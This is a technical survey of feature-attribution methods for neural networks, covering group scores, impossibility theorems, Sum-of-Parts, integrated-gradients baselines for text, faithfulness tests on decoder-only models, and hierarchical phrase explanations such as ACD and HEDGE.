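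The total error grows exponentially with the number of features $d$, but so does the number of sets, so the average error can still be small. If every feature scores zero, the error on each set equals the output, and the total is $2 \cdot 2^{d/3}$. For 18 features, the total is 128 across 262,144 sets, an average of about 0.0005. However, the errors fall on the sets that contain a whole product, including the full input, which readers most want explained.

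Single-feature scores can mispredict the effect of deletion even for the earlier product $f = x_1x_2$, where removing either feature or both lowers the output by 1. A score of 1 for each feature is correct when only one is removed, but the two scores add up to a predicted drop of 2 when both are. Putting both features in one group with a score of 1, and counting the group as removed once either feature is gone, gives the correct drop in all three cases.

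### Groups that match the model's terms

For a polynomial with $m$ terms, You and colleagues prove that $m$ groups are enough to bring both insertion and deletion errors to zero. They assign each term a group containing its features and set the group's score to the term's value at the input. A term contributes its full value when all its features are present, but if any is missing, the product is zero and the group's score isn't counted.

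The proof assumes that the terms are already known. Any function of present and absent features is a sum of such terms, but with $d$ features there can be up to $2^d - 1$ of them besides a constant. For 20 features, that is more than a million groups, too many to read. The result is useful only if a few terms account for most of the output, and the theorem does not show whether this is true of real networks.

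The groups must also overlap. In the three-feature example, feature 2 belongs to both groups. Any division of the three features into separate groups leaves a total error of at least 2, the same as for single features. For example, an explanation that uses {1, 2} and {3} can't predict that feature 2 adds 1 when feature 3 is present. The zero-error result therefore doesn't support methods that put every feature in exactly one group, such as groupShapley or LIME with superpixels. XRAI starts with overlapping segments, but each pixel enters its final explanation only once.

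### Complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a feature's score can be used to tell how the model behaves near the input. Someone refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. The theorem applies to attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. IG has both properties, as do Shapley values that replace absent features with baseline values.

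A pair of functions shows the problem. Take a single feature with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & x \le 0.75 \\ 3 - 2x & x > 0.75 \end{cases}$$

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in each case. But near the input, $f_A$ rises as the feature increases, while $f_B$ falls. An applicant therefore can't tell from the score whether to raise the feature or lower it.

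Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to any two kinds of behaviour near the input. They assume that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability of ruling it out when the model doesn't. For any test based only on the scores, measured on the models where it does worst,

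$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves exactly 1. The theorem is about the worst case, so the scores may still be informative for the networks people train. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell which direction of change in a feature raises the output, and which features the output is sensitive to. SHAP (the standard software for Shapley values) and IG were close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests used ten single pixels per picture, so they provide no direct evidence about regions.

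This theorem also limits group scores. Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to sets of features, and their test can use the complete list of scores. Summed group scores are calculated from that list, so they can't contain more information. Joint scores fail too. If the feature in the example shares a group with others that the model ignores, the group's joint score is 1 for both $f_A$ and $f_B$.

They advise defining the question and then querying the model directly, by changing the feature and recording the output. This also works for a group of features. For example, Hryniewska and colleagues changed the colour of a skin lesion, and the predicted class changed. For very small changes to a single feature, the gradient at the input is enough.

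The counterexamples in Bilodeau's theorem need only a few linear pieces, although You et al. describe the theorem as concerning highly non-linear models and contrast it with their result for simple functions. A more important difference is that their result concerns insertion error, which measures whether scores predict the effect of adding features to a baseline. It applies to one given function and any scores, whereas Bilodeau's theorem concerns small changes near the input and covers only complete and linear methods.

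### Rankings that change with retraining

In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a model trained several times on the same data with different random seeds. They want a ranking of features that is faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model relies more on $j$. A stable ranking is the same for every retrained model. A complete ranking orders every pair of features. Completeness in this sense does not require scores to add up to the model's output.

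They assume that for two strongly correlated features, $j$ and $k$, some retrained models rely more on $j$ and others more on $k$. A complete ranking has to put one of the two first, say $j$. If the ranking is also stable, it puts $j$ first for every model, so it isn't faithful to the models that rely more on $k$.

The paper's example is a credit model in which income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated. Depending on the random seed, the lender could tell a rejected applicant that the main reason was low income or high debt. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores over many retrained models (25 in their standard procedure) and reporting features as tied if their scores are still too close to separate.

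Grouping avoids this result as long as all the interchangeable features are in the same group and readers accept that the features within it are not ranked. An idealised calculation in the preprint shows why for models built from a sequence of decision trees. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, about 84 of every 100 splits use whichever feature the first tree picks, and 16 use the other. Retraining can swap the two numbers, but the group's total is always 100. The imbalance was much smaller in the experiments, with a ratio between 1.3 and 2.5 depending on the depth of the trees, compared with 5.3 in the calculation.

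The preprint's evidence on how similar features must be for their order to flip is inconsistent. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the features' true effects, the order flipped in 48% of comparisons in one experiment and in none in another. The short proof doesn't depend on either result.

Dividing a group's score among its members, as Owen values do, brings the instability back. If a protected column nearly duplicates another in its group, retraining the model could change which of the two scores higher, so an auditor would need to average the Owen values over several retrained models.

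The two reasons for grouping features also lead to different groups. Grouping features that interact in the model, for example by being multiplied together, helps reduce insertion error even if the features are statistically independent. Stable rankings require grouping features that carry the same information, even if the model only adds them together. A clustering based on correlation, like the one Aas and colleagues used for bank customers, can therefore make rankings more stable but separate features that interact in the model.

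### How Sum-of-Parts works

A self-attributing network computes its output as a weighted sum of contributions from subsets of the input. Earlier versions used single features, fixed image patches or one selected subset. Sum-of-Parts builds such a network around an existing model, called the backbone, and learns a new set of groups for every input.

The method treats small image patches or tokens as its features. In the experiments, the vision transformer divides a photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A copy of the backbone's earlier layers turns each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the rest of the image. An attention module, which learns how strongly patches relate to one another, then produces up to 20 sets of weights over the patches. For each set, the method forms a group from the 20% of patches with the highest weights, about 39, and blacks out the others. A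 patch can be in several groups or in none.

The backbone then makes a separate prediction from each masked image. Its own weights stay frozen, so it can't adapt to the masks. A second attention module gives each group's prediction $y_i$ a weight $c_i$, and the final output is

$$f(x) = c_1y_1 + c_2y_2 + \dots + c_my_m$$

This module uses sparsemax, a function that produces weights adding up to 1 and, unlike softmax, sets small ones to exactly zero. For example, it turns the raw values 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 for three groups into the weights 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the groups score 6, 4 and 1 for the class "beagle", the output is 3.6 + 1.6 = 5.2, and the explanation consists of the first two groups, which contribute 3.6 and 1.6.

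Training uses only the correct labels, with no examples of good groups. Keeping the top 20% is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient, so during training the method also scales each prediction by the attention on the selected patches minus the attention on the rest. If a group helps, the module learns to put more attention on its patches.

The theorem that motivated the method guarantees zero error, but this guarantee doesn't apply to the finished method, which averages the groups' outputs instead of adding them. In the three-feature example, the backbone outputs 1 for {1, 2} and 1 for {2, 3}. Under the theorem, these add up to 2, but the finished method's weights sum to 1, so it can only average them, which gives 1. Averaging may still work well for classification, where the correct class only has to score highest.

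### Accuracy and group quality

Weiqiu You and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. ImageNet-S consists of photographs with outlines of the main object. CosmoGrid contains simulated maps of matter in the universe, from which a network estimates two cosmological parameters. For MultiRC, a model built on BERT, an older language model, judges whether an answer to a question is correct according to a passage of text.

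The comparison of Sum-of-Parts with ordinary attribution methods treats each method's top 20% of features as a single group, and the backbone predicts from that group alone. In the table, FullGrad is a gradient-based method, and FRESH is a self-attributing method that selects features by the backbone's attention. Overlap is the area or text that a group shares with the object's outline or the text people marked as evidence, divided by the total that the two cover together. Purity measures how well groups match two structures that cosmologists recognise, empty voids and dense clusters.

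| Method | ImageNet-S error | ImageNet-S overlap | CosmoGrid squared error | CosmoGrid purity | MultiRC error | MultiRC overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, full input | 0.097 | – | 0.009 | – | 0.318 | – |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.630 | 0.025 | 0.647 | 0.366 | 0.176 |
| SHAP | 0.306 | 0.391 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.455 | 0.135 |
| LIME | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.049 | 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.177 |
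| FullGrad | 0.448 | 0.511 | 0.036 | 0.529 | 0.396 | 0.107 |
| RISE | 0.732 | 0.131 | 0.036 | 0.342 | 0.366 | 0.150 |
| FRESH | 0.537 | 0.464 | – | – | 0.386 | 0.176 |

On the two image tasks, Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error of the methods that use groups and the best match with recognisable structures. On text, its error equalled RISE's, and its overlap with the evidence people had marked was just below LIME's. All three leading methods had a low overlap of about 0.18, so none selected much of that evidence without also selecting a lot of other text.

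The comparison favours Sum-of-Parts in one respect, because it can use 20 groups, which together can cover far more than 20% of the image, while each attribution method gets one group. On ImageNet-S, performance stopped improving at about five groups, and the error was 6 percentage points higher with two groups than with five. If five groups do about as well as 20, the error with two would be roughly 0.33, worse than SHAP with a single group. The advantage over SHAP therefore seems to come from having several groups rather than from better individual groups. Stopping at five would also cut backbone predictions per image from 20 to 5.

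Sum-of-Parts also did best on adapted insertion and deletion curves for ImageNet-S. Standard curves require a ranking of individual features, so You and colleagues instead grew or shrank all the groups at once, in steps of 10% of the features. On MultiRC, Sum-of-Parts had the best insertion score but the worst deletion score of the 12 methods. You and colleagues argue that the deletion test favours models that depend on only a few features. Each method ran on its own version of the model, so differences between the curves partly reflect the models rather than the explanations.

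In the cosmology task, the groups produced a result that specialists could check. When estimating the density of matter, the model gave voids an average weight of 50.7% and clusters 34.0%. This agrees with earlier work that found voids to be the most important feature on low-noise maps.

### A new model with its own groups

Sum-of-Parts explains the new network, not the backbone. On ImageNet-S, the backbone's error is 9.7% and the new network's is 26.7%, so on at least 17% of the images the new network is wrong and the backbone is right. The new network's groups can't explain the backbone's answers on those images, and may not explain its answers on others. Someone who wants these explanations for a model already in use would have to replace it with a less accurate one.

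Some of the lost accuracy may come from blacking out 80% of the image, since the backbone rarely or never saw such images in training. You et al. reply that vision transformers tolerate missing patches better than convolutional networks, and that zeros are less unnatural in maps of matter than in photographs.

Even for the new network, the explanation is exact only at the last step. The contributions always add up to the output, which You and colleagues report as a perfect fidelity score. But the modules that choose the groups and weights have access to the whole image. In the beagle example, the explanation shows that one group contributed 3.6, but not why that group received a weight of 0.6 or why those 39 patches were grouped together.

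Learned groups can also be hard to describe. The method doesn't require the patches in a group to touch, and in text a group can consist of tokens scattered across a passage. The same is true of groups that other methods find by searching for interacting words. You et al. blurred the attention weights for photographs and text to make the groups more contiguous, so some of that contiguity comes from the blur rather than the model. They left the blur out for the cosmological maps, where they had no reason to prefer connected groups. Group size is also fixed, so if a bird covers only ten patches, a group of 39 has to include at least 29 patches of background.

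Finally, the choice of a group can leak the answer. The module that proposes groups has access to the whole image, so it could learn to select patches at the top for dogs and at the bottom for cats. A later component could then recognise the class from the mask's shape, regardless of what the patches contain. The frozen backbone makes this less likely because it never learned such a code, but the module that weights the groups is trained together with the one that proposes them, so it could learn one. Masks with partial values would also leak information, because a patch dimmed to 1% is still faintly present. You et al. therefore make every patch either fully visible or black.

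They checked for leakage by training a separate network to predict the class from the masks alone. It was right 0.10% of the time with masks from Sum-of-Parts, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, and 13.40% of the time with masks from FullGrad. This is good evidence that the Sum-of-Parts masks don't contain a simple code for the class, although a stronger network might find one that this network missed. A high score would not prove that there was such a code either, because an accurate outline of a giraffe reveals the class by its shape. The result for Sum-of-Parts is therefore slightly puzzling, since its groups matched the outlines of objects better than FullGrad's did, yet the network's accuracy on its masks was no better than chance.

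## Applying XRAI's steps to text

Kapishnikov and colleagues thought XRAI could work on other kinds of data, but they tested it only on images. An equivalent for text would need candidate groups of words, a score for every word, a rule for choosing between groups, and a way of removing words to test the result. Text versions of all four exist, but none works quite as it does for images.

### Candidate spans

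In a language model, the closest equivalent to similar colours is similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. But words with similar embeddings are often alternatives to each other, such as "good" and "bad", rather than words that work together. In "The plot is not bad", "not" reverses the meaning of "bad", although the two words are not alike.

Position is a more practical guide for grouping words. A text of $n$ words contains $n(n+1)/2$ spans, or unbroken runs of words: 15 for five words and 5,050 for a hundred. A program can therefore list every span of a short text. Windows of two, four and eight words could replace the six scales at which XRAI segments an image. A parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases within phrases, also provides nested candidates, much as XRAI's pool can contain an eye inside a head. But the phrases depend on the parser's grammar. Some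 grammars put "is", "not" and "bad" in one phrase without grouping "not bad" within it, so "not bad" would never be a candidate.

Spans also work poorly when related words are far apart. In "I did not, despite the trailer, find it bad", the shortest span that contains both "not" and "bad" has seven words. If those two words have a combined score of 0.30 and the other five score zero, the span's average is about 0.04, compared with 0.15 for "not bad" alone.

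Minimum sizes and margins of a few units matter much more in text than in images. XRAI's minimum of 20 pixels is about 0.02% of a 299-by-299 image, while a minimum of two words is 40% of a five-word sentence. Widening "not bad" by one word on each side, as XRAI widens its segments by 5 pixels, would add "is" and the word after "bad". The unit of length also matters, because models often split rare words into several tokens. If a surname of four tokens has a total score of 0.20, it scores 0.20 per word but only 0.05 per token.

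### How a token gets its score

IG needs a continuous path from the baseline to the input, and no word lies halfway between "good" and a blank. It therefore runs on the embeddings. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, which gives every dimension of a word's embedding its own IG score and adds them up. If $e_{ik}$ is dimension $k$ of word $i$ and $e'_k$ is the same dimension of the baseline, the word's score is

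$$s_i = \sum_{k=1}^{D} (e_{ik} - e'_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ik}}\, d\alpha$$

where the gradient is taken at each point $\alpha$ of the path. A token's score is thus already a summed score for a group of $D$ numbers, usually hundreds or thousands.

The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a word's score. Suppose a word has the embedding (0.4, −0.2), and the model's gradient is 1 in the first dimension and 0.5 in the second everywhere on the path from the baseline to the embedding. The word scores 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 with a baseline of (0, 0), but −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45 with a baseline of (0.5, 0.5).

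### Zero, padding and mask baselines

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros as the baseline for text. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so the zero vector is the extreme case of an unimportant word, even though it isn't a valid input. They also want the model's output at the baseline to be close to zero, so that the scores describe the input and not the baseline. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports no recognisable pattern in IG's scores for a question-answering model, and speculates that the zero baseline was the main cause.

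Another option is the padding token, which fills up short texts so that all inputs in a batch have the same length. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues against the padding token because its embedding is untrained and could lie close to that of a meaningful word. The paper recommends the mask token instead, which models such as BERT learn to replace with the missing word. Since the mask token can stand for any word, its embedding should ideally be about equally close to those of all words.

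*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask, but suggests the opposite problem with padding, that training may have changed its embedding. Whether that happens depends on how the model was built. For a maximum length of 100 tokens, the paper measured a model output of 0.07 with the mask baseline and 1.12 with padding. If a text of that length has an output of 1, its scores add up to 0.93 against the mask baseline and −0.12 against padding. XRAI would therefore count the text as a whole for the class with the mask baseline and against it with padding. The mask had little advantage for a single token, with an output of 1.36 compared with 1.40 for padding. For ten tokens, the outputs were 0.48 with the mask and 0.97 with padding.

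*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares zero, mean, padding and mask baselines for integrated gradients (IG) and chooses zero. Zero was consistently among the best when the researchers removed the top-ranked words or kept only those words, though the differences were sometimes small. The mask baseline did best when they checked how many integration steps IG needs. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tests IG in eight configurations that combine a zero or mask baseline, 100 or 1,000 steps, and probabilities or raw scores as the output.

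Most models that generate text cannot use a mask baseline. These models are decoder-only, or autoregressive. They predict each token from the ones before it, and their training data usually contains no masks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such models have no trained baseline and never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The paper uses a mask baseline for its own model, but that model's training data contained masks throughout, so theSolution does not help with existing decoder-only models.

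XRAI's pair of baselines has no equivalent for text either. Black and white are the two ends of every pixel's range, so a pixel value's distances to them always add up to the same total. Embedding dimensions have no natural ends, and the total is larger for values that lie outside the two baselines. With baselines of 0 and 1, for example, the distances add up to 1 for a value of 0.5 but to 5 for a value of 3. Words far from both baselines would therefore get more weight. Using the lowest and highest value of each dimension across the vocabulary as baselines would enclose every word, but neither vector would represent the absence of a word.

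### Paths closer to real words

Even with a good baseline, a straight line through the embedding space can pass through areas far from any word. Sanyal and Ren argue that gradients there are unreliable because the model was trained only on the embeddings of real tokens. Their method, Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG), bends the path to keep it closer to those embeddings.

DIG starts at the word and searches its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for the next point, called an anchor. Every dimension must move steadily from the word's value to the baseline's, without overshooting. If an anchor breaks this rule in some dimension, DIG replaces that value with one a small step from the word towards the baseline. For example, with a word at (4, 4), a baseline at (0, 0) and a path of four steps, an anchor at (1, 5) keeps its first value because 1 lies between 0 and 4. Its second value lies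 outside that range, so DIG replaces it with 4 − 4/4 = 3, and the path goes through (1, 3). DIG then looks for the next anchor near (1, 5) and repeats the process. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest correction, and another picks the one with the most dimensions already in range.

Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on three BERT-type models and three datasets of film reviews. For DistilBERT on single sentences, removing the 20% of words that IG ranked highest lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.248 on average, while removing DIG's top 20% lowered it by up to 0.310. They report that DIG did better than IG in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. (In one of the eight, RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, IG was level with DIG on this measure, at 0.149 against 0.148.)

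The reason for the improvement is less certain. The path's distance from real words correlated only weakly with explanation quality on average (0.32), and the correlation was −0.68 in the worst case. When Sanyal and Ren chose anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, they still obtained 90% of DIG's advantage over IG on one dataset and 65% on another, measured by the change in log probability. The search for neighbouring words therefore accounts for only part of the gain.

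DIG keeps completeness, which XRAI's summed scores depend on. However, adding points to the path changes the path, so it no longer makes the total more accurate. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between existing points, which in one test reduced the error in the total from 4.9% to 1.9%. DIG still has the baseline problem because its path ends at the baseline. It also chooses neighbours for each word separately, so the words at one step of the path may not form a sensible sentence.

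### The density rule on a short sentence

For text, each word has a score, as each pixel does in XRAI. Suppose a sentiment model gives the words of "The plot is not bad" the scores 0, 0.05, 0.01, 0.50 and −0.20, where positive scores count towards a favourable review.

These scores could come from a simple model. Let $p$, $i$, $n$ and $b$ stand for how far "plot", "is", "not" and "bad" have moved from the baseline to their real values, each from 0 to 1, and let

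$$f = 0.05\,p + 0.01\,i - 0.7\,b + n\,b$$

On its own, "bad" lowers the output by 0.7 and "not" has no effect, but together they raise it by 0.30. IG divides the interaction $nb$ equally, so "not" gets 0.50 and "bad" gets −0.7 + 0.5 = −0.20. The table shows which span wins for each set of candidates, and how much the output changes when only that span is added to the baseline.

| Candidates | Winner | Score per word | Actual change in output |
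|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | "not" | 0.50 | 0 |
| All two-word windows | "is not" | 0.255 | 0.01 |
| All three-word windows | "plot is not" | 0.187 | 0.06 |
| "not bad", "is not bad" and "The plot" | "not bad" | 0.15 | 0.30 |

When the candidates are single words, "not" ranks first and "bad" ranks last. This ranking is partly right, because removing "not" from the full sentence lowers the output by 1, but it separates two words whose effects depend on each other. Requiring at least two words does not fix this by itself, because "is not" ranks above "not bad" when every two-word window is a candidate. "Not bad" ranks first only in the last row, where every candidate that includes "not" also includes "bad". The model and the word scores are the same in every row, but the explanation changes with the minimum size and the boundaries of the spans.

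The result for single words holds for every text because a phrase's average score can't exceed the score of its highest-scoring word. If all single words are candidates, XRAI's rule sorts the words by score, and adding longer spans changes nothing except when there are ties. The minimum segment size prevents this in images, but in text, any minimum short enough to allow two-word phrases still leaves a strong preference for short spans.

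A negative review in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows a similar split in a real language model. The review contains the phrase "very little positive". Several attribution methods highlighted "positive" or words near it but tended to miss the phrase that reverses its meaning. The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with the model's attention and highlighted all of "very little positive". This example was chosen to illustrate Grad-ELLM, so it doesn't show how often such splits occur.

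### Integrated Directional Gradients

*Integrated Directional Gradients* (Sikdar et al., 2021) probably describes the closest published method to XRAI for text. The method takes candidate phrases from a parse tree and, like IG, scores them with gradients along a path from a baseline. For each phrase, it measures how the output changes as all the phrase's words move together towards their real values.

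Up to a scaling factor, the result for a phrase is the sum of its words' IG scores rather than a joint score, because the path is the same for every phrase and a gradient in a combined direction is a weighted sum of the gradients for its parts. The method takes the absolute value of this result, then adds the results for all the smaller phrases and words inside the phrase.

A phrase's final value can therefore never be lower than the value of any phrase it contains. This replaces XRAI's preference for short spans with a preference for long ones, and the whole sentence always has the highest value. A reader has to look instead at how the values grow from one level of the tree to the next. A reader also can't tell from the values whether a phrase counts for or against the prediction.

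Sikdar and colleagues analysed two text classifiers on three sentiment datasets and report that the method captured the effects of negations and conjunctions. It is therefore relevant to phrases such as "not bad", but sentiment classification is a narrow test, and decoder-only models also raise the baseline problem. Other methods build phrases from measured interactions between words rather than taking them from a parser.

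### Removing words

XRAI's tests blur regions of an image and gradually sharpen them, which can't be done with words. Deleting a word leaves either a gap that the model may never have seen in training or a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Deleting "not" from "The plot is not bad" gives "The plot is bad", so the output changes because the text now makes the opposite claim. Deleting "not bad" leaves the unfinished "The plot is".

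Some researchers use a softer test that randomly replaces token embeddings with zeros, with each token's probability set by its attribution score. One version tests whether high-scoring tokens are enough for the prediction by keeping them most often. Another tests whether they are necessary by removing them most often. Averaging over many altered copies gives a gradual measure, but each copy still contains zero vectors.

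*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found a flaw in this test. Methods that give higher scores keep more words, and can look better for that reason alone. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and IG kept 18, and the random scores then did better than IG at preserving the output (0.132 against 0.089). The paper corrects this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen to give every method the same average. For example, taking square roots turns scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 into 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which raises their average from 0.42 to 0.6. The correction makes the number of words equal but not the amount of information, so keeping "not" counts the same as keeping "the". XRAI's tests approximate the amount of information in an image with its compressed size.

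### Faithfulness in decoder-only models

All of these steps depend on the token scores being faithful. The same paper tested their faithfulness on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight decoder-only model, with long film reviews (IMDb), single sentences from reviews (SST2) and yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ). The deletion and insertion scores both measure how often the predicted class flips, so a higher deletion score and a lower insertion score are better. Value Zeroing measures a token's importance by setting its internal representation to zero.

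| Method | IMDb deletion | SST2 deletion | BoolQ deletion | IMDb insertion | SST2 insertion | BoolQ insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.217 | 0.114 |
| Random order | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.172 | 0.258 | 0.209 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.249 | 0.083 | 0.175 | 0.190 |

IG was clearly better than a random order at insertion on all three datasets. At deletion, it was slightly worse than random on both sentiment datasets and better only on BoolQ. This may be because reviewers repeat their opinions, so other words can support the prediction after the top-ranked ones are removed. But Value Zeroing did much better on the same reviews, so repetition isn't the whole explanation.

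The softer tests gave a similar result for a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. Averaged over five datasets, IG scored 0.601 at preserving the output, compared with 0.510 for random scores, but 0.366 at disrupting it, compared with 0.377. In tests on smaller models, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the information, whereas a short explanation shows the reader only a few words.

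These results may underestimate IG because the paper used only 16 integration steps, while Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300. The difference between sentiment and BoolQ is consistent with a 2021 survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, which reported that IG's faithfulness on text depends on the task.

Another recent comparison is even less encouraging. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had two small Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and then write five explanations of each answer. They ranked the explanations by how closely each one's token scores matched those for the answer, once with LIME and once with a form of IG. On 10,880 questions, the two methods agreed on the best explanation about 20% of the time, and their agreement on the top three was about 0.6.

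Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would agree on the best one 20% of the time and share 60% of their top three on average. When they trained a model to give more consistent explanations according to one method, the improvement mostly did not appear under the other. These results measure how much the methods disagree, not how faithful either one is, so either could still be right.

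Summing unreliable token scores could still produce useful phrase scores if the errors within a phrase cancelled out, as Kapishnikov and colleagues observed for image regions. In "not bad", the summed score is correct even though neither word's score describes that word's effect alone. This works because the phrase contains the whole interaction, and it would fail for "is not", which contains only part of it. A fair test on decoder-only models would compare parse-tree phrases with random spans of the same length, using the same token scores for both, to measure what the choice of phrases adds.

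## Building phrases from word interactions

A parser groups words by grammar, whether or not the model combines them. Another family of methods measures how much words change each other's effect on the model's output and builds phrases from the words that interact most. The first of these methods explained small networks that classified single sentences, while the newest can handle inputs of several hundred words.

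### Interaction scores

Suppose a sentiment model gives an output of 0 with both words of "never fails" masked. Showing only "never" gives −0.3, showing only "fails" gives −0.5, and showing both gives 0.4. If the words acted separately, their effects would add up to −0.8. The interaction score is the difference between the actual joint effect and that sum:

$$I(i,j) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

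Here it is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.2. A score of zero means the two words act independently. A negative score often means they repeat each other. For example, if "great" and "superb" each raise the output by 0.5 but together raise it by only 0.7, their interaction is −0.3.

Single-word scores don't show the reversal in "never fails". Either word alone lowers the output, yet both have positive Shapley values, 0.3 for "never" and 0.1 for "fails". Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) illustrate this problem in *SPEX* with "Her acting never fails to impress", where single-word methods credit both words with positive sentiment.

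The interaction between two words can also depend on the rest of the sentence, so a method has to either keep the other words, hide them or average over both options. A method can't test every combination of words. A text of 300 words has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, and according to Kang and colleagues, methods that list all combinations can handle only about 20 inputs.

### Merging upward

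Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which starts with single words and extends them into phrases. It needs access to the network's internal values. For a chosen group of words, it splits the output of every layer into a part $\beta$ that comes from the group and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else. At a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative values with zero, the new parts are

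$$\beta' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta + \gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$$

If $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = -3$, the total is −1 and the ReLU outputs 0, but the group still gets 2 and the rest gets −2. The group therefore keeps credit for a contribution that other words cancelled. The group's score is its $\beta$ at the last layer, and calculating it takes about as much computation as running the network once.

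ACD first scores every word and selects those with the highest scores. It then tries to extend each selected phrase by one word on either side, and ranks the longer phrases by how much their scores exceed the original phrase's. It repeats this until it has selected the whole text. In the paper's illustration, "very" joins "good" to form a strongly positive phrase, and "not" then makes the phrase negative. A text of 20 words has 210 spans, so ACD needs at most 210 scores.

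Singh and colleagues call the increase in score an interaction, but the increase includes the new word's own effect. If "superb" contributes 0.6 wherever it appears, adding it to a neighbouring phrase raises that phrase's score by 0.6 without any interaction. ACD may therefore join strong words that act separately before it joins weaker words that depend on each other.

The same procedure works on images, where regions grow by adding adjacent patches. For VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, Singh and colleagues started from 14-by-14 superpixels to save computation. The regions depend on the network's scores, whereas LIME's and XRAI's segments depend on colour. In a photograph of an ice hockey player, the score for "puck" stood out from the scores for other classes only after a region on the puck merged with one on the player's skates. The network had apparently learned to treat skates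 as evidence for a puck.

For text, they used ACD to explain an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, trained on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). In one review that the LSTM wrongly classified as positive, ACD correctly identified a positive phrase about the cast and a negative phrase about the film, and the error appeared only when the two phrases merged.

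Eleven graduate students then used the explanations to decide which of two networks was more accurate. One network in each pair was a copy weakened by shuffling some of its weights. On SST, the students did better than chance with ACD and with contextual decomposition scores alone, but the difference between the two was not significant, so there is little evidence that the hierarchy helped them choose between text models. On ImageNet, the students beat chance only with ACD, and its advantage over the other methods had p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. They also ranked ACD highest for trust on both datasets, but this ranking does not show that its explanations were correct.

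The hierarchy also depends heavily on how ACD scores groups. Singh and colleagues made small changes to images of handwritten digits to fool the network, then compared the order of merging before and after. The correlation between the two orders was 0.59 to 0.76 when they scored groups with contextual decomposition, but only 0.13 to 0.26 when they scored groups by hiding them.

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, kept the upward merging but changed how phrases are scored. They measure a phrase's effect in many contexts, using a language model to generate the surrounding words, and average the results, so the score depends less on one particular sentence. They applied the method to LSTMs and BERT.

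### Splitting downward

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, work in the opposite direction. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts it where the two sides have the lowest interaction score. It needs only the model's output probabilities.

For each possible cut, HEDGE applies the interaction formula to the spans on either side and averages the result over the combinations of visible and hidden neighbouring spans. After making a cut, it scores each new span by showing the model only that span, with padding in place of the other words. The score is the probability of the predicted class minus the highest probability of any other class. For example, if the model predicts "positive" with a probability of 0.8 and "negative" with 0.2 for "not a bad" alone, the span scores 0.6.

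Finding the cuts takes most of the computation. With two neighbouring spans, each possible cut requires up to 16 model outputs. HEDGE evaluates up to 190 possible cuts for a 20-word text, which takes about 3,000 outputs if it doesn't reuse any. The linear complexity that Chen, Zheng and Ji report covers only the scores of the finished spans.

Merging upward with the same interaction formula worked less well than splitting downward. Merging starts with many small pieces, and errors in their interaction scores carry over into every later step. In "a waste of good performance", merging upward connected "waste" and "good" only at the last step, while splitting downward kept "waste of good" together.

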